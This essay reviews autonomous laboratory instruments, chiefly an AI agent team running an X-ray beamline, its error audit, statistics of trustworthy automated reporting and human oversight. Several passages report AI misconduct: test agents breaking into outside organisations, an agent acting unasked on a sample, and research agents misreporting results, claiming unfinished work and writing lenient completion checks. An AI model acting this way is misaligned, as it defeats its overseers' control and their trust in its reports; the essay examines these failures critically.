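The beam was 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres wide, so each image covered only a small patch of film, and a map needed images from many positions. In the first session, the system searched for where the sixfold peak was strongest, and later measured a second sample, made of manganese ferrite particles. In the second session, it located a distinct region of the nanorod film and traced its edge. In the third, it followed the orientation of both kinds of packing at once.

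In the most interesting map, from the third session, the direction of the lying rods turned gradually through most of 180° around one point that looked like a defect. The hexagonal domains showed no consistent relation to the rods' direction. Luthra and colleagues do not report measuring the same places with another instrument, so these findings still lack the kind of independent confirmation that Xu and colleagues ask for.

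### Programs that run without the agents

Software had chosen measurements at this beamline before. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Smarter Experiments for Faster Materials Discovery* describes an algorithm that chose and carried out the next step of an X-ray experiment without human intervention. Noack, Doerk and colleagues (2020) refined the method in *Autonomous Materials Discovery Driven by Gaussian Process Regression with Inhomogeneous Measurement Noise*. A standard Gaussian process assumes every measurement is equally noisy, but at a beamline the noise depends on the exposure time and how well a curve fits the data. Their version gives each measurement its own noise level, so a poor fit distorts the map less.

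Someone still had to adapt the analysis and the steering to each new experiment. *VISION* (2024) describes an earlier assistant from the Brookhaven group that let users operate the beamline by voice. In VISION-CC, agents build the whole measuring loop and rebuild it when the scientist wants something different.

| Agent | Job | Established software it used |
|---|---|---|
| Team Lead | Turns the scientist's aims into tasks for the others | Claude Code's tools for running a team of agents |
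| Operator | Moves the sample and records images | Bluesky |
| Analyst | Reduces each image to a few numbers | SciAnalysis |
| GP agent | Sets up the choice of the next position | gpCAM, a Gaussian-process program |
| Writer | Produces live plots and reports | None named |

The agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8. Each specialist agent had a folder of instructions and examples for its job. The agents called a separate calculation tool for X-ray geometry and material properties instead of relying on the model for the numbers.

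Once the loop was running, three ordinary programs passed the work along by means of text files:

1. The gpCAM program wrote down the number and position of the next measurement.
2. The operator program moved the stage to that position, recorded an image and wrote down the file name.
3. The analysis program extracted quantities such as the height of a peak and added them to a log.
4. The gpCAM program read the new line, updated its model and chose another position.

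No language model has to act during this cycle, so an agent cannot get a coordinate wrong halfway through a scan. A fixed program also handled the coordinates on the Tennessee microscope that Slautin and colleagues built, but before every loop the agent had to specify what kind of place to measure. At Brookhaven, the agents could leave the programs running while they and the scientist prepared the next change.

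The established packages were only part of the code. Over the three sessions, the agents made 445 edits to the loop's programs, changing about 27,000 lines. Scientists had tested gpCAM's mathematics over several years, but the agents wrote the code that specified what it should look for, how noisy the data were and how far apart the points should be. Mistakes in that code could spoil a scan even if gpCAM worked correctly.

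The main protection against unsafe movements was the beamline's usual motor limits, which are hard limits as defined earlier. The scientist could also cut the agents off by closing the program that connected them to the beamline. The Operator agent was very cautious and asked permission even to make slight changes to a sample name.

### Changes in minutes

An autonomous experiment at a beamline typically needs three experts, one each for acquisition, analysis and optimisation, who must all be available at the same time. Luthra and colleagues say that a basic set-up at this beamline used to take about six hours, and later modifications took a few hours each. A complicated change might have to wait months for the next booking.

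Using VISION-CC, one scientist requested 23 changes to the running experiment, such as a new objective, acquisition function or search area. The first measurement under the changed set-up came a median of 22 minutes after the request and 12 minutes after the scientist's final approval.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up before the first autonomous measurement | 113 min | 100 min | 133 min |
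| Changes that reached a measurement | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Median time from request | 15 min | 22 min | 53 min |
| Median time from final approval | 11 min | 17 min | 14 min |

In the second session, for example, the scientist switched from looking for strong peaks to looking for a boundary. The new acquisition function favoured uncertain positions where the predicted signal changed most steeply. The first measurement using it came 21 minutes after the request.

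The third session's requests were more ambitious. One, which took 47 minutes, required the system to follow the orientation of two structures with several Gaussian processes. Waits were longer overall in that session, but the wait after final approval was about the same as before, so most of the extra time seems to have gone into working out each change and agreeing on it.

The older figures are the group's own account of past practice, and nobody made the same 23 changes the old way for comparison. But 22 minutes is so much shorter than a few hours that the advantage would remain even if those figures were moderately inaccurate. The benefit is greatest when a change could not otherwise have been made during the booked time.

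The estimate for future set-ups is weaker. Luthra and colleagues think a basic autonomous experiment could now take about an hour to prepare. They added the fastest time for each of four stages (16, 13, 16 and 5 minutes), taken from different sessions, but no session took less than 100 minutes. An hour is plausible for a simple experiment, since the third session spent 84 minutes on advanced analysis and steering, but the group has not yet demonstrated it. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to write and test the agents' instructions beforehand.

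### Who proposed and who decided

The scientist wrote 820 of the 4,794 messages, or about 17%, but less than 1% of the text measured in tokens. Over roughly 50 hours, the scientist sent a message about every four minutes on average. The instrument chose its own measurement positions, but the experiment as a whole had frequent human input.

A token count is a poor measure of influence, because a single sentence can redirect the experiment. Luthra and colleagues therefore traced ideas to the participant who decided what to do with them. They counted any proposed course of action as an idea, and any commitment to an action, postponement or refusal as a decision. In each session, participants decided on between 191 and 259 ideas that another participant had proposed. The scientist decided 51–55% of these and the Team Lead 35–44%.

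This measure excludes decisions participants made on their own ideas, such as when the Team Lead proposes a fix and carries it out. Across all decisions, the Team Lead made 53–58% and the scientist 31–38%. So the agents settled most questions, while the scientist had the larger say over other participants' proposals.

Neither figure weights decisions by importance, so choosing a new scientific target counts the same as approving a file name. In about half of the decisions (41–56%), the scientist adopted an idea from the Team Lead, and the transcripts cannot show whether the scientist thought hard about a proposal before agreeing to it.

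The scientist's ideas led to code changes more often than the agents' did. Between 48% and 61% of the scientist's ideas led to an edit, compared with 36–45% of the Team Lead's. This difference may be a poor measure of the ideas' quality, since the agents were there to carry out the scientist's requests.

The transcripts include one example of a useful division of labour. During the second session, the scientist noticed that measurement 460 seemed to have a peak that the others lacked. The Team Lead asked the Analyst to compare it with neighbouring measurements. The Analyst's first script missed the peak, but the agent could also read images, so it estimated the peak's position from a plot and wrote a second script that located it accurately. The scientist then used the peak to guide the search for the region's boundary.

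In terms of the four questions from the first section, the scientist set the objective and gpCAM chose the next position. The beamline software took the measurement, and the agents made most of the repairs to faulty programs. The scientist and the agents shared the job of judging the results.

### Errors the scientist saw in the plots

Luthra and colleagues found 392 corrections in the transcripts. The scientist caught the error first in 57 of them, about 15%. These were a small share, but they included errors that could have changed the scientific result, several of which were visible in the Writer's plots.

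In one case, the scientist noticed that the measurements had shifted towards the hexagonal packing, although the target was the layered one. The Team Lead and the GP agent traced this to a bias in how the system chose positions, and corrected it. A bias like this may not produce an error message, because the program can follow its formula exactly and still fill the map with valid measurements of the wrong structure.

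The scientist also found orientations on the map that came from fits without valid peaks. A fitting program can return an angle even when it is fitting only noise, and on a map that angle looks like any other. The Analyst corrected these fits. In the published map, hatching marks places without an identified orientation.

The third error was a setting that never took effect. In the third session, the minimum distance between measurements was supposed to be 0.01 millimetres, and the Team Lead confirmed that the setting was in place. But the scientist saw in a plot that the positions still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres. The GP agent then found and corrected the fault in the code.

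This fault probably caused little data loss, because the beam was at least 0.1 millimetres wide and neighbouring measurements overlapped. Still, it shows why checking a setting is not enough. Xu and colleagues recommend recording the commanded condition separately from the one the apparatus produced. Here, a short program could have compared the logged positions with the intended spacing and raised an alarm. *APEXA* describes a related problem in analysing X-ray data, where models wrote up calibration comparisons that had never run. Even a fit that did run could report success after returning roughly its starting value.

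It is less clear that a person was needed to find these errors. The Analyst could read plots, as it did with the extra peak, so an agent told to inspect every new map might have noticed the grid. Noticing the shift towards hexagonal packing also required knowing what the scientist wanted at that moment. The group did not test how many of the 57 errors an agent inspecting every new map would have caught.

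### Errors the agents caught

The scientist introduced 21 errors, mostly slips or inaccurate estimates. One was the wrong data folder, which the Team Lead corrected. Another was a scattering value that was off by a factor of ten. Because this value is inversely related to distance in the sample, the analysis would have looked for a structure ten times too large or too small. The Team Lead spotted the mistake and the Analyst confirmed it.

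The scientist also gave a nominal distance between the sample and the detector. The Analyst used a measurement of silver behenate, a standard calibration material, to show that this distance was inaccurate. In the third session, the scientist said that no data had been collected yet, and the Team Lead pointed to files already on the disk. Agents were well placed to catch such errors because they could check the evidence in a file or a calculation.

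The Team Lead introduced 45–61% of the errors, but it also wrote about 70% of the messages. Over the three sessions, the audit attributed about six errors to it per 100 messages, compared with about 22 for the specialists and three for the scientist. The specialists' high rate does not necessarily mean they were careless, because they did much of their work in code and sent few messages about it, so each message covered more work.

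Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant in making, catching or repairing the error, and 40–55% involved at least two agents. Because the agents ran on the same model, they may share blind spots that a second person would not have. But they had different files and instructions, which gave them some independent evidence.

The second session shows how this can help. The Team Lead's context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, was only a fifth as large as in the other sessions. The software had to condense the Team Lead's history 21 times, compared with once or twice in the others. The specialists caught 43 of the Team Lead's 73 errors, many of them mistaken statements about the specialists' own programs.

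About a third to two-fifths of the corrections were minor, requiring only a clearer or more accurate statement and no change to the code or settings. The audit can include only errors that someone caught, so it does not show how many mistakes remained in the final maps.

### What the three sessions leave uncertain

All three sessions had one scientist, one beamline and one agent platform. Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that the findings may not carry over to other teams or fields. They suggest that VISION-CC could make autonomous experiments accessible to people with less expertise, but no newcomer used it in this study. A newcomer might not notice if a convincing map showed the wrong kind of packing.

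Luthra and colleagues also did not run the experiment without the scientist, so we can't tell whether the agents would have found the sampling bias a few minutes later or finished the session with a misleading map. They did not compare the team with a single agent using the same software either. That comparison would be worth making, because Johnson and Abshire found no consistent advantage in adding agents on Zeiss's X-ray microscopes. Luthra and colleagues give practical reasons for having specialist agents, such as letting analysis continue while the scientist plans the next step with the Team Lead, but did not measure the benefit.

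Contributions about methods or science rose from 46% in the first session to 56% and 61% in the next two, while those about running the system fell. Luthra and colleagues attribute this to the initial work of setting up the system. That seems likely, but the objectives also became harder, which could have had the same effect.

### How the group audited the transcripts

Reading nearly 4,800 messages and tracing each decision by hand would have taken a long time, so a language model did most of the audit. The model, Claude Opus 5.5, comes from the same company as the agents' model. It worked in stages:

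1. It labelled each message by its purpose, such as an idea, a decision or a correction, without seeing who had sent it.
2. It read the relevant messages in context and listed the individual contributions in each one.
3. It linked decisions to earlier ideas, and corrections to the errors and repairs they concerned.
4. It connected decisions to the edits that carried them out and to the results that followed.

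At each stage, the model labeled the same material two or three times with differently worded prompts. A link counted only if two of three checks supported it. The repeated labels agreed closely, but that mostly shows the model was consistent with itself.

For an outside check, two people labelled samples of the material, as did two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Luthra and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

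κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. For example, the two people assigned the same purpose to 57% of 60 messages. They would have agreed on about 19% by chance, so κ is (0.57 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or 0.47. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| What the raters judged | Two people | Audit and each person | Audit and each OpenAI model |
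|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of 60 messages | 0.47 | 0.44 and 0.48 | 0.68 and 0.71 |
| Whether 68 status and other messages involved interpretation | 0.22 | 0.16 and 0.36 | 0.60 and 0.53 |
| Whether 51 ideas, decisions, findings and corrections involved interpretation | 0.38 | 0.23 and 0.19 | 0.73 and 0.88 |

The audit agreed with each person on a message's purpose about as well as the two people agreed with each other. The sample included 17 messages chosen for their difficulty, which probably lowered the scores. Many disagreements were between similar categories, such as an idea and a decision.

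The people disagreed much more about whether a message contained interpretation or judgement. The audit applied that label to 90% of the sampled ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, while one person applied it to 65% and the other to 49%. Luthra and colleagues explain that the language models followed the written definition and counted any interpretation, while the people tended to apply the label only when interpretation made up most of the message. The paper's claim that 61–67% of all messages involved interpretation or judgement therefore depends heavily on the definition.

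The figures for corrections are more reliable. One person checked 21 randomly chosen chains of events around a correction and accepted 18 in full, including who had done what. The two OpenAI models accepted 84% and 79% of all 392 chains. When Luthra and colleagues kept only the chains that both models accepted, 58–70% of corrections still involved more than one participant, almost the same as before.

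The evidence on decisions is weaker. The human check covered only 13 randomly chosen chains, of which eight were accepted, so the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 86%. The OpenAI models accepted 87% and 84% of a larger sample of 450. When the group used that sample to recalculate the share of decisions that drew on someone else's ideas or evidence, it fell only slightly, from 42–52% to 37–46%.

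They report no such recalculation for the scientist's 51–55% share of decisions on other participants' ideas. That figure depends on linking each decision to the idea it took up, and the checkers rejected this kind of link most often. It is safer to read the figure as "about half" than as a majority.

The study identifies its human raters only by the initials ET and GL, which match those of two authors, Esther Tsai and Gunik Luthra. If these are the same people, they understood the experiment well but were not independent judges. Outsiders can check part of the work because the group has published its definitions, its prompts and an edited excerpt of the second session's audit. The full audit data are available on request, subject to the facility's security policy.

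## What has to be trusted before an instrument reports on its own

At Brookhaven, a scientist who was watching the plots found several errors that could have changed the result. An instrument that reports on its own has no such observer, so readers need other reasons to trust its results. Six conditions matter most, and the seven cases differ widely in how well they meet them.

| Case | Objective captures the question | Instrument is calibrated and detects faults | Analysis recognises unfamiliar samples | Hard limits bound its actions | Record is complete | Something confirms the result |
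|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rovers | Partly: brightness or a template stands in for scientific interest | Partly: cancels a target if the rover has moved, but people had to diagnose sun glare | No: a mineral that matches no rule gets the standard reading | Yes, in the flight software | Photographs show where the laser hit | Scientists interpret every spectrum |
| Supernova network | Yes, for one common class | Partly: poor spectra tend to score too low to classify | Partly: can leave a spectrum unclassified | Software blocks duplicate requests | Partly: comments beside each candidate | A spectrum checks the target; other groups can check the class later |
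| Microscopes that choose sites | Partly: a loop's area or a model's uncertainty stands in | Weak: drift or a worn tip can look like a difference in the sample | Partly: one method seeks unusual patches | Dose limits proposed, not tested | Ordinary files omit the reasons for choices | Full scans, in a few tests |
| A-Lab | Partly for making predicted compounds, no for discovery | Some scans started too high to show a decisive peak | No: known disordered compounds passed as new | Not part of the dispute | Partly: critics rebuilt patterns from graphs | Later refits by hand supported 36 of 57 targets |
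| Agents under test | Set tasks only | One agent never identified a bent tip | Not tested | Weak: one agent approached a surface unasked | Logs revealed actions nobody had requested | Known answers and expert checks |
| Plain-language microscopes | Partly: "tilt" became "rotate" | Partly: people supplied a corrected camera length | Not tested | Yes for the instrument, no for the beam dose | Good on one system: a replay matched 11 of 13 choices | None reported |
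| Synchrotron team | Partly: the search shifted to the wrong structure until the scientist noticed | A standard material exposed a wrong distance, but one setting failed silently | Partly: fits to noise reached the map | Yes, motor limits | Full transcripts | None reported |

"Not tested" and "none reported" mean that the published account gives no information, and the instrument may do better than that account shows. Xu and colleagues likewise count an unreported capability as unrecorded in their survey.

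The groups have done best at setting hard limits, probably because a damaged instrument is expensive and limits on voltage or motor position are easy to define. They have done worst at recognising unfamiliar samples and confirming results. Doing well in one area doesn't make up for doing badly in another. For example, if an instrument searches for the wrong structure, a complete log helps people find the mistake but doesn't correct the map.

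### Calibration, and limits outside the agent

A program has a record of the commands it sent, but the apparatus may have done something different. Xu and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A pipette set to deliver 200 microlitres delivers 200 half the time and 188 the other half, and the reaction works only at 200. A model given only the commands would correctly infer that the reaction works half the time, but it could not distinguish an unreliable reaction from an unreliable pipette, however often the experiment was repeated. Weighing each delivery would show that the pipette was at fault.

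*Beyond FAIR Data* (Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trap in the 118,298 records that a real scanning probe microscope saved between 2023 and 2026. The probe's resonance frequencies fall into several bands, and within each main band temperature explains at most 6% of the variation. Most of the rest comes from differences in the probe and how it touched the surface. Yet a plot of frequency against temperature could easily be mistaken for evidence of a thermal effect.

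The files did not record tip changes, so Kalinin and colleagues inferred them from jumps in the calibration values. They found 360 or 489 separate periods, depending on how large a jump they counted. If someone had swapped a tip for an identical one, the files would not show it.

An instrument can check for such changes by measuring a reference sample at intervals. Factories have long used a similar method, statistical process control, which Walter Shewhart set out in 1931. The instrument measures how much the reference reading normally varies and stops when a reading falls, say, more than three standard deviations from the average. If the variation follows a bell curve, that happens by chance about once in 370 checks. The reference has to test the quantity the report relies on, since a sharp image of a test grid is little evidence that the spectra are still accurate.

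Instructions alone do not keep an agent within bounds, as incidents in 2026 showed when agents being tested acted on real outside systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Anthropic's agents breached three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

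Kalinin and colleagues want manufacturers to supply a separate safety module, called a "Guardian Angel". It would compare every proposed action with the state of the instrument and probe, the type of sample and the history of failures, and it would log the actions it refused. It could block a voltage that would destroy the film being studied but is harmless to another, a danger that a single fixed ceiling would miss. But a module that learns from past failures can be wrong about a new material, so it makes sense to keep the fixed limits as well.

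### When the target is rare

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong about most of what it reports. Suppose a sample has 10,000 sites and 1% of them are interesting. A detector with 95% sensitivity flags 95 of the 100 interesting sites. If its specificity is 98%, it also flags 2% of the 9,900 ordinary sites, which is 198. Only 95 of the 293 flagged sites, or about 32%, are interesting.

In general, the share of reports that are real is

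s p / (s p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

where s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and p is the share of sites that are interesting. Where targets are rare, the specificity matters far more than the sensitivity. Finding all 100 interesting sites would raise the share only to 34%. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the false finds to about 10, and 91% of the reports would be real.

SNIascore's low error rate would therefore be much less reassuring in a search for something rare. If only 1% of the objects were Type Ia supernovae, and the looser setting still recognised 90% of them and mislabelled 0.6% of the rest, about four in ten of its identifications would be wrong.

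Measuring each of the 293 flagged sites a second time can remove most of the false finds. If the second measurement has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, it keeps about 90 of the 95 real finds and 4 of the 198 false ones. Then 96% of the remaining reports are real. The instrument can't calculate these figures without a rough estimate of p, which is hard to get from sites that it chose because they looked promising.

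### A sample the instrument picked for itself

Suppose that 200 of a film's 10,000 sites, or 2%, contain an unusual structure. A microscope searching for this structure measures 100 sites and finds it in 50. The search succeeded, but a report that half the film has this structure would overstate its frequency by a factor of 25.

This mistake is harder to spot in less extreme cases, such as when an instrument reports an average response or a correlation from sites it chose. Xu and colleagues raise the same problem in the case of two autonomous underwater vehicles that mapped patches of phytoplankton and used the maps to direct their sampling. The vehicles' measurements are therefore not an unbiased estimate of the whole area.

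If the instrument chose its sites partly at random and recorded each site's probability of being chosen, an analyst can remove the bias. Suppose the software used the overview image to mark 320 of the 10,000 sites as promising. It then randomly picked 80 of those, each with a probability of 1 in 4, and 20 of the other 9,680, each with a probability of 1 in 484. All 50 finds were among the promising sites, so each represents four sites on the film, and the estimate is 50 × 4 = 200 sites, or 2%.

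The general formula, which survey statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is

estimated share = (1/N) Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here N is the number of sites in the whole sample, yᵢ is 1 if measured site i is interesting and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the probability that the instrument would choose that site. The sum runs over the measured sites.

The correction depends heavily on what is found at the unpromising sites. If one of those 20 sites had been interesting, it would have counted for 484 sites and raised the estimate from 2% to 6.8%. The correction can't account for sites that had no chance of selection. This is a problem for most of the microscopes described earlier, because a program that always takes the highest-scoring site gives every other site a probability of zero at that step. A team that wants to describe the whole sample has to choose sites partly at random, and Xu and colleagues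 ask that the record include the selection probabilities.

A simpler method is to take some of the measurements at random sites. Suppose the microscope measures 20 sites chosen at random from the whole film and finds no interesting structure. If half the film had the structure, that would happen about once in a million times, so this small sample is enough to rule out the reported 50%. It is too small to establish the true share, because finding none in 20 is compatible with any share up to about 14%. If six of 300 random sites had the structure, the estimated range would be roughly 0.7% to 4.3%.

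A microscope with a Gaussian process could instead average the model's predictions over the whole film. This avoids giving extra weight to the chosen sites, but it relies on the model being right at unmeasured sites. Xu and colleagues point out that checking the model only at the sites it chose can't show whether it is, because errors elsewhere go undetected. Taking a share of the measurements at random sites also provides that check.

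Failed measurements can distort the sample too. Suppose half the sites have a response of 1 and half a response of 3, so the true average is 2. If half the measurements of the weak sites fail, dropping the failures gives an average of 2.33, and recording them as zeros gives 1.75. Xu and colleagues therefore want separate labels for a valid positive result, a valid negative result, an inconclusive measurement, an apparatus failure, and a response known only to lie within a range, such as below the detector's limit.

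### What the objective leaves unseen

Even with the proportions corrected, an instrument reports only on what it was set up to measure. A microscope that scores hysteresis loops by their area can estimate the average area correctly and never report that some loops have a strange shape. Xu and colleagues give a related example from event-driven microscopy, in which the microscope takes images faster once software detects a particular biological event. If the software was trained only on familiar kinds of event, an unfamiliar one never triggers the faster imaging.

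The data an instrument collects by default limits what can be recovered later. PIXL measures every point of its scan, so a mineral that no rule anticipated is still in the data, although its spectrum is noisier. FAST skips some points, so a faint feature among them may be missing from the data entirely.

Some teams spend measurements on things the objective doesn't reward. PATHFINDER favours patches that look unlike those already measured. Xu and colleagues mention Dual-GP, a method that assesses the raw data as they arrive and lets a person step in when a result is unanticipated. They also recommend keeping some exploratory measurements and holding some back from the model. Novelty scores like PATHFINDER's are more efficient when the surprise is visible in the overview image, but only random measurements don't depend on anybody's idea of what a surprise looks like.

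Random measurements can easily miss very rare, unexpected features, though. An instrument needs about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of landing at least once on a feature that covers 1% of the sample. A session of 100 measurements can't reach that chance even if all of them are random, so its report should state the size of feature it could have missed.

Data that nobody needs at the time can also prove useful later. Kalinin and colleagues cite a group that went back through 8,470 robotic experiments on growing perovskite crystals and noticed that the outcome depended on humidity. The group then ran 1,296 more experiments to test whether traces of water were responsible. Kalinin and colleagues argue from this case that instruments should log temperature, humidity and vibration even if the controlling program doesn't use them.

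### Samples unlike the training data

Even if an instrument measures something new, its analysis may give it a familiar name. Many classifiers compute a score for each known class, then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes, the usual formula gives the first class a probability of

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where a and b are the two scores. If a is 5 and b is 1, the answer is 98%. If a is −5 and b is −9, it is also 98%, because only the difference between the scores matters. The second sample may resemble neither class, but the probability gives no hint of that.

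The analysis therefore needs a separate test of whether a sample fits any known class. The test can measure how far the sample lies from the training examples, or how much of the signal remains unexplained after the best fit. For example, unexplained peaks in a diffraction pattern may reveal a missing phase even when the software assigns high confidence to the phases it has named. The test works only if a new material changes the part of the signal that the test measures. A new disordered crystal would pass if its X-ray pattern were nearly the same as that of a known ordered one.

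A model's own uncertainty could also serve as a warning, but it needs testing before anyone relies on it. Kalinin's three models were overconfident even on the sample that supplied their training spectra, and there is little reason to expect them to do better on a new material.

Xu and colleagues suggest a stricter test that holds back whole batches of prepared samples, not just individual images. Images from one batch share its preparation and often its flaws, so a model can do well on unseen images from a familiar batch but fail on a new one. To test how the analysis handles unfamiliar classes, a team can also exclude one known class from training and count how often the analysis leaves examples of that class unclassified.

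Declining to answer can also lose information. If the program drops every sample it doesn't recognise, the final report covers only the familiar ones and leaves out the most interesting part of the session. The report should list the unrecognised samples separately, with their raw data attached.

### Many reliable steps in a row

An unattended experiment is a series of steps, and the report depends on all of them. If 20 steps each succeed 99% of the time and fail independently, all of them succeed in about 82% of runs (0.99²⁰), so nearly one run in five contains at least one failure. For 95% of runs to be free of failures, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

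Failures in a real laboratory are often connected. If every failure had the same cause, such as a power cut, all the steps would succeed or fail together, and the whole chain would succeed 99% of the time. In the worst case, where no two failures ever fell in the same run, it would succeed 80% of the time, only slightly less often than if failures were independent. Shared causes do more harm through errors such as a wrong calibration, which affects every measurement in the session and doesn't average out when the measurements are repeated.

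An unnoticed failure is worse than one that stops the run and loses time, because it ends up in the report. If a check after each step catches nine failures in ten, the chance of an unnoticed failure at any step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and about 98% of runs have no unnoticed failures. Adding fairly good checks is usually easier than making every step ten times as reliable.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of how small failures add up. The study graded research papers written by AI agents against detailed lists of integrity checks. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the agents, passed 97.8% of the individual checks, but only 11 of its 15 papers passed all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90.4% of the checks, and four of its papers passed all of them.

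### Why the reasons have to be written down at the time

When a report looks doubtful, people need to know what the instrument did and why. Kalinin and colleagues tested how much of this they could reconstruct from the microscope archive, and they recovered a good deal about the actions. For example, in sessions that people appeared to be running, operators spent nearly a third of the measuring time on retries, imaging the same place again with different settings. Someone had judged each earlier image inadequate, but the files don't record why.

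The files also lack more basic information. They don't record whether a person, a script or an agent was in control, though about half of the measuring took place outside normal working hours. Kalinin and colleagues had to guess from the timing of the measurements, which tends to be more regular in automated runs. They could identify the material in only about 20% of the records, mainly from the names users gave their folders. Settings that an operator tried without saving an image are missing, as are many failed operations.

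They propose that a decision record should contain, for each choice the software makes:

- the goal and the evidence available at the time
- the score or reward in use
- the candidate actions, with their estimated value or uncertainty
- the action selected and how long the choice took
- the response of the safety check, and any human override
- the outcome

One suggestion is a lighter record for people, covering only the choices with large consequences, such as why someone selected a region or ended the experiment. Asking an operator to explain every turn of a knob would be impractical.

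The list of candidates is particularly useful because it shows what the instrument passed over. If the record also includes the selection probabilities, other scientists can correct for the sampling bias. A language model's written explanation is weaker evidence, because the model may give a plausible reason that had little to do with the action. A choice that somebody can replay is better, as when the Tennessee group reran its site-picking program on the stored maps.

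### Reports that contradict their logs

A complete log is only useful if the report agrees with it, and recent studies of AI-written research suggest that we can't assume it does. Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, to propose follow-up projects to 15 scientific papers. One project was to find a better way of choosing measurements in autonomous experiments, building on a method already used for X-ray scattering. Nine AI agents each attempted every project and had to submit a paper with its code and logs.

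Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. In 85 of them, reported numbers contradicted the evidence. In 90, the paper didn't match its code, and in 68, it described work that the agent had never completed as done. The agents had received the rules beforehand, including one that the numbers in the paper must trace to the logs.

The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it failed a single check. But when Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the checks, the number of acceptable papers rose only from 21 to 31, and six of the nine agents still had none. A more serious caveat is that GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, so its first place deserves some suspicion. The projects were also entirely computational, so the failure rates can't be applied to a microscope, although a physical experiment has all the same opportunities for error plus several others.

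Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the runs and found that in 58 the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings each, but the program that launched the tests included only one setting. The agent then wrote a completion check that used the launcher's list of tests, so it reported 41 of 41 complete even though four planned tests had never started. A check on an instrument can fail in the same way if it compares the log with the commands the program issued rather than with the original plan.

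Tracing each number to a log is a good start, but a genuine number can still be attributed to the wrong thing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines this problem in papers by AI research agents. On a microscope, the equivalent would be a real spectrum attributed to the wrong site.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found four other problems in systems that automate research: unsuitable benchmarks, test data leaking into development, misused metrics, and choosing which results to report after seeing them. Luthra and colleagues note that these failures were often hard to detect from the finished paper alone, and that auditing was much more effective with access to the full logs and code. They also describe a study by Zhong and colleagues in which agents inflated their results when they could score their own work, for instance by testing on a favourable subset of the data. Zhong's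 group then had one separate agent score the results on held-out data and another audit every run.

### What counts as confirmation

Logs and audits can show that a report describes the experiment accurately, but confirming the finding takes new evidence. Picking the best of many noisy results introduces a bias that can be large. If 20 samples are identical and each measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one unit, the highest reading will be about 1.9 units too high on average. Measuring that sample again removes the bias if the new reading replaces the old one instead of being averaged with it.

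Repeating a measurement on the same sample can't reveal a fault in the sample's preparation. Xu and colleagues point out that measuring a freshly prepared sample can, but any error in the measuring method remains. Changing the method deals with that error, though two methods may share an error. In the earlier example of 293 flagged regions, suppose that half of the 198 false finds were specks of dust that trigger both detectors. The second measurement would then leave about 101 false finds and 90 real ones, so fewer than half of the "confirmed" regions would be real.

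Repeating measurements cannot distinguish between two explanations if both predict the same data for every measurement the instrument can make. This problem arose with some of the A-Lab's ordered and disordered compounds. In such cases, the instrument should report both explanations and the kind of measurement that would distinguish them.

Xu and colleagues suggest giving every claim a status. A claim is "open" when first proposed and "pending" during follow-up. It becomes "supported" if it meets a standard fixed in advance and "unsupported" if it fails. It is "confirmed" only if it meets the standard and also holds up against new observations that weren't used to propose it. On this scale, the Palomar system's public classifications are supported at best, because the system uses the same spectrum to propose and justify each one. Astronomers can still use a classification that arrives within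 minutes, as long as they know it is unconfirmed.

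## Which decisions should stay with people

An instrument can label a claim "supported" without help, but someone still has to decide whether to publish it. Other decisions come up throughout a session, from focusing the microscope to using the last piece of a sample. Most researchers who build autonomous instruments want people to keep some of these decisions, but they disagree about which ones, partly because their instruments differ.

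### Where research groups draw the line

In their 2021 review, Kalinin and colleagues say that microscopy software should take over routine tuning and the choices that come too fast for a person, while the operator should keep the slow ones, such as which features are worth looking for. They say this aim differs from that of self-driving car developers, who want to do without the driver.

In the workflow described in *Human-in-the-loop* (Kalinin, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the software moves the beam and chooses measurements at the instrument's speed. The operator watches how quickly the model learns and where the beam has been on the sample, and can change which part of a spectrum counts towards the score. The paper argues for keeping the operator because automated searches easily get stuck, and because no score available during the session can replace an objective such as a longer-lasting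 solar cell, which may take years to assess.

They expected this arrangement to suit microscopy for several years. By 2026, the Tennessee group, which includes Kalinin, had already let an agent choose the kind of site, the voltage range and when to stop.

The supernova team makes perhaps the clearest case for removing people. Adam Miller, who led the work, says in Northwestern University's announcement that this "provides more time for the research team to analyze their observations" and develop new hypotheses. The announcement's claim that automation also bypasses human error is less convincing, because BTSbot was trained on people's labels and made slightly more wrong selections than they did.

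Another argument for autonomy is scale. The A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026). *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on liquid-handling robots and not the rover software of the same name, points out that no human can audit every well on every plate. It proposes software that checks the protocol before the run and monitors the robot during it.

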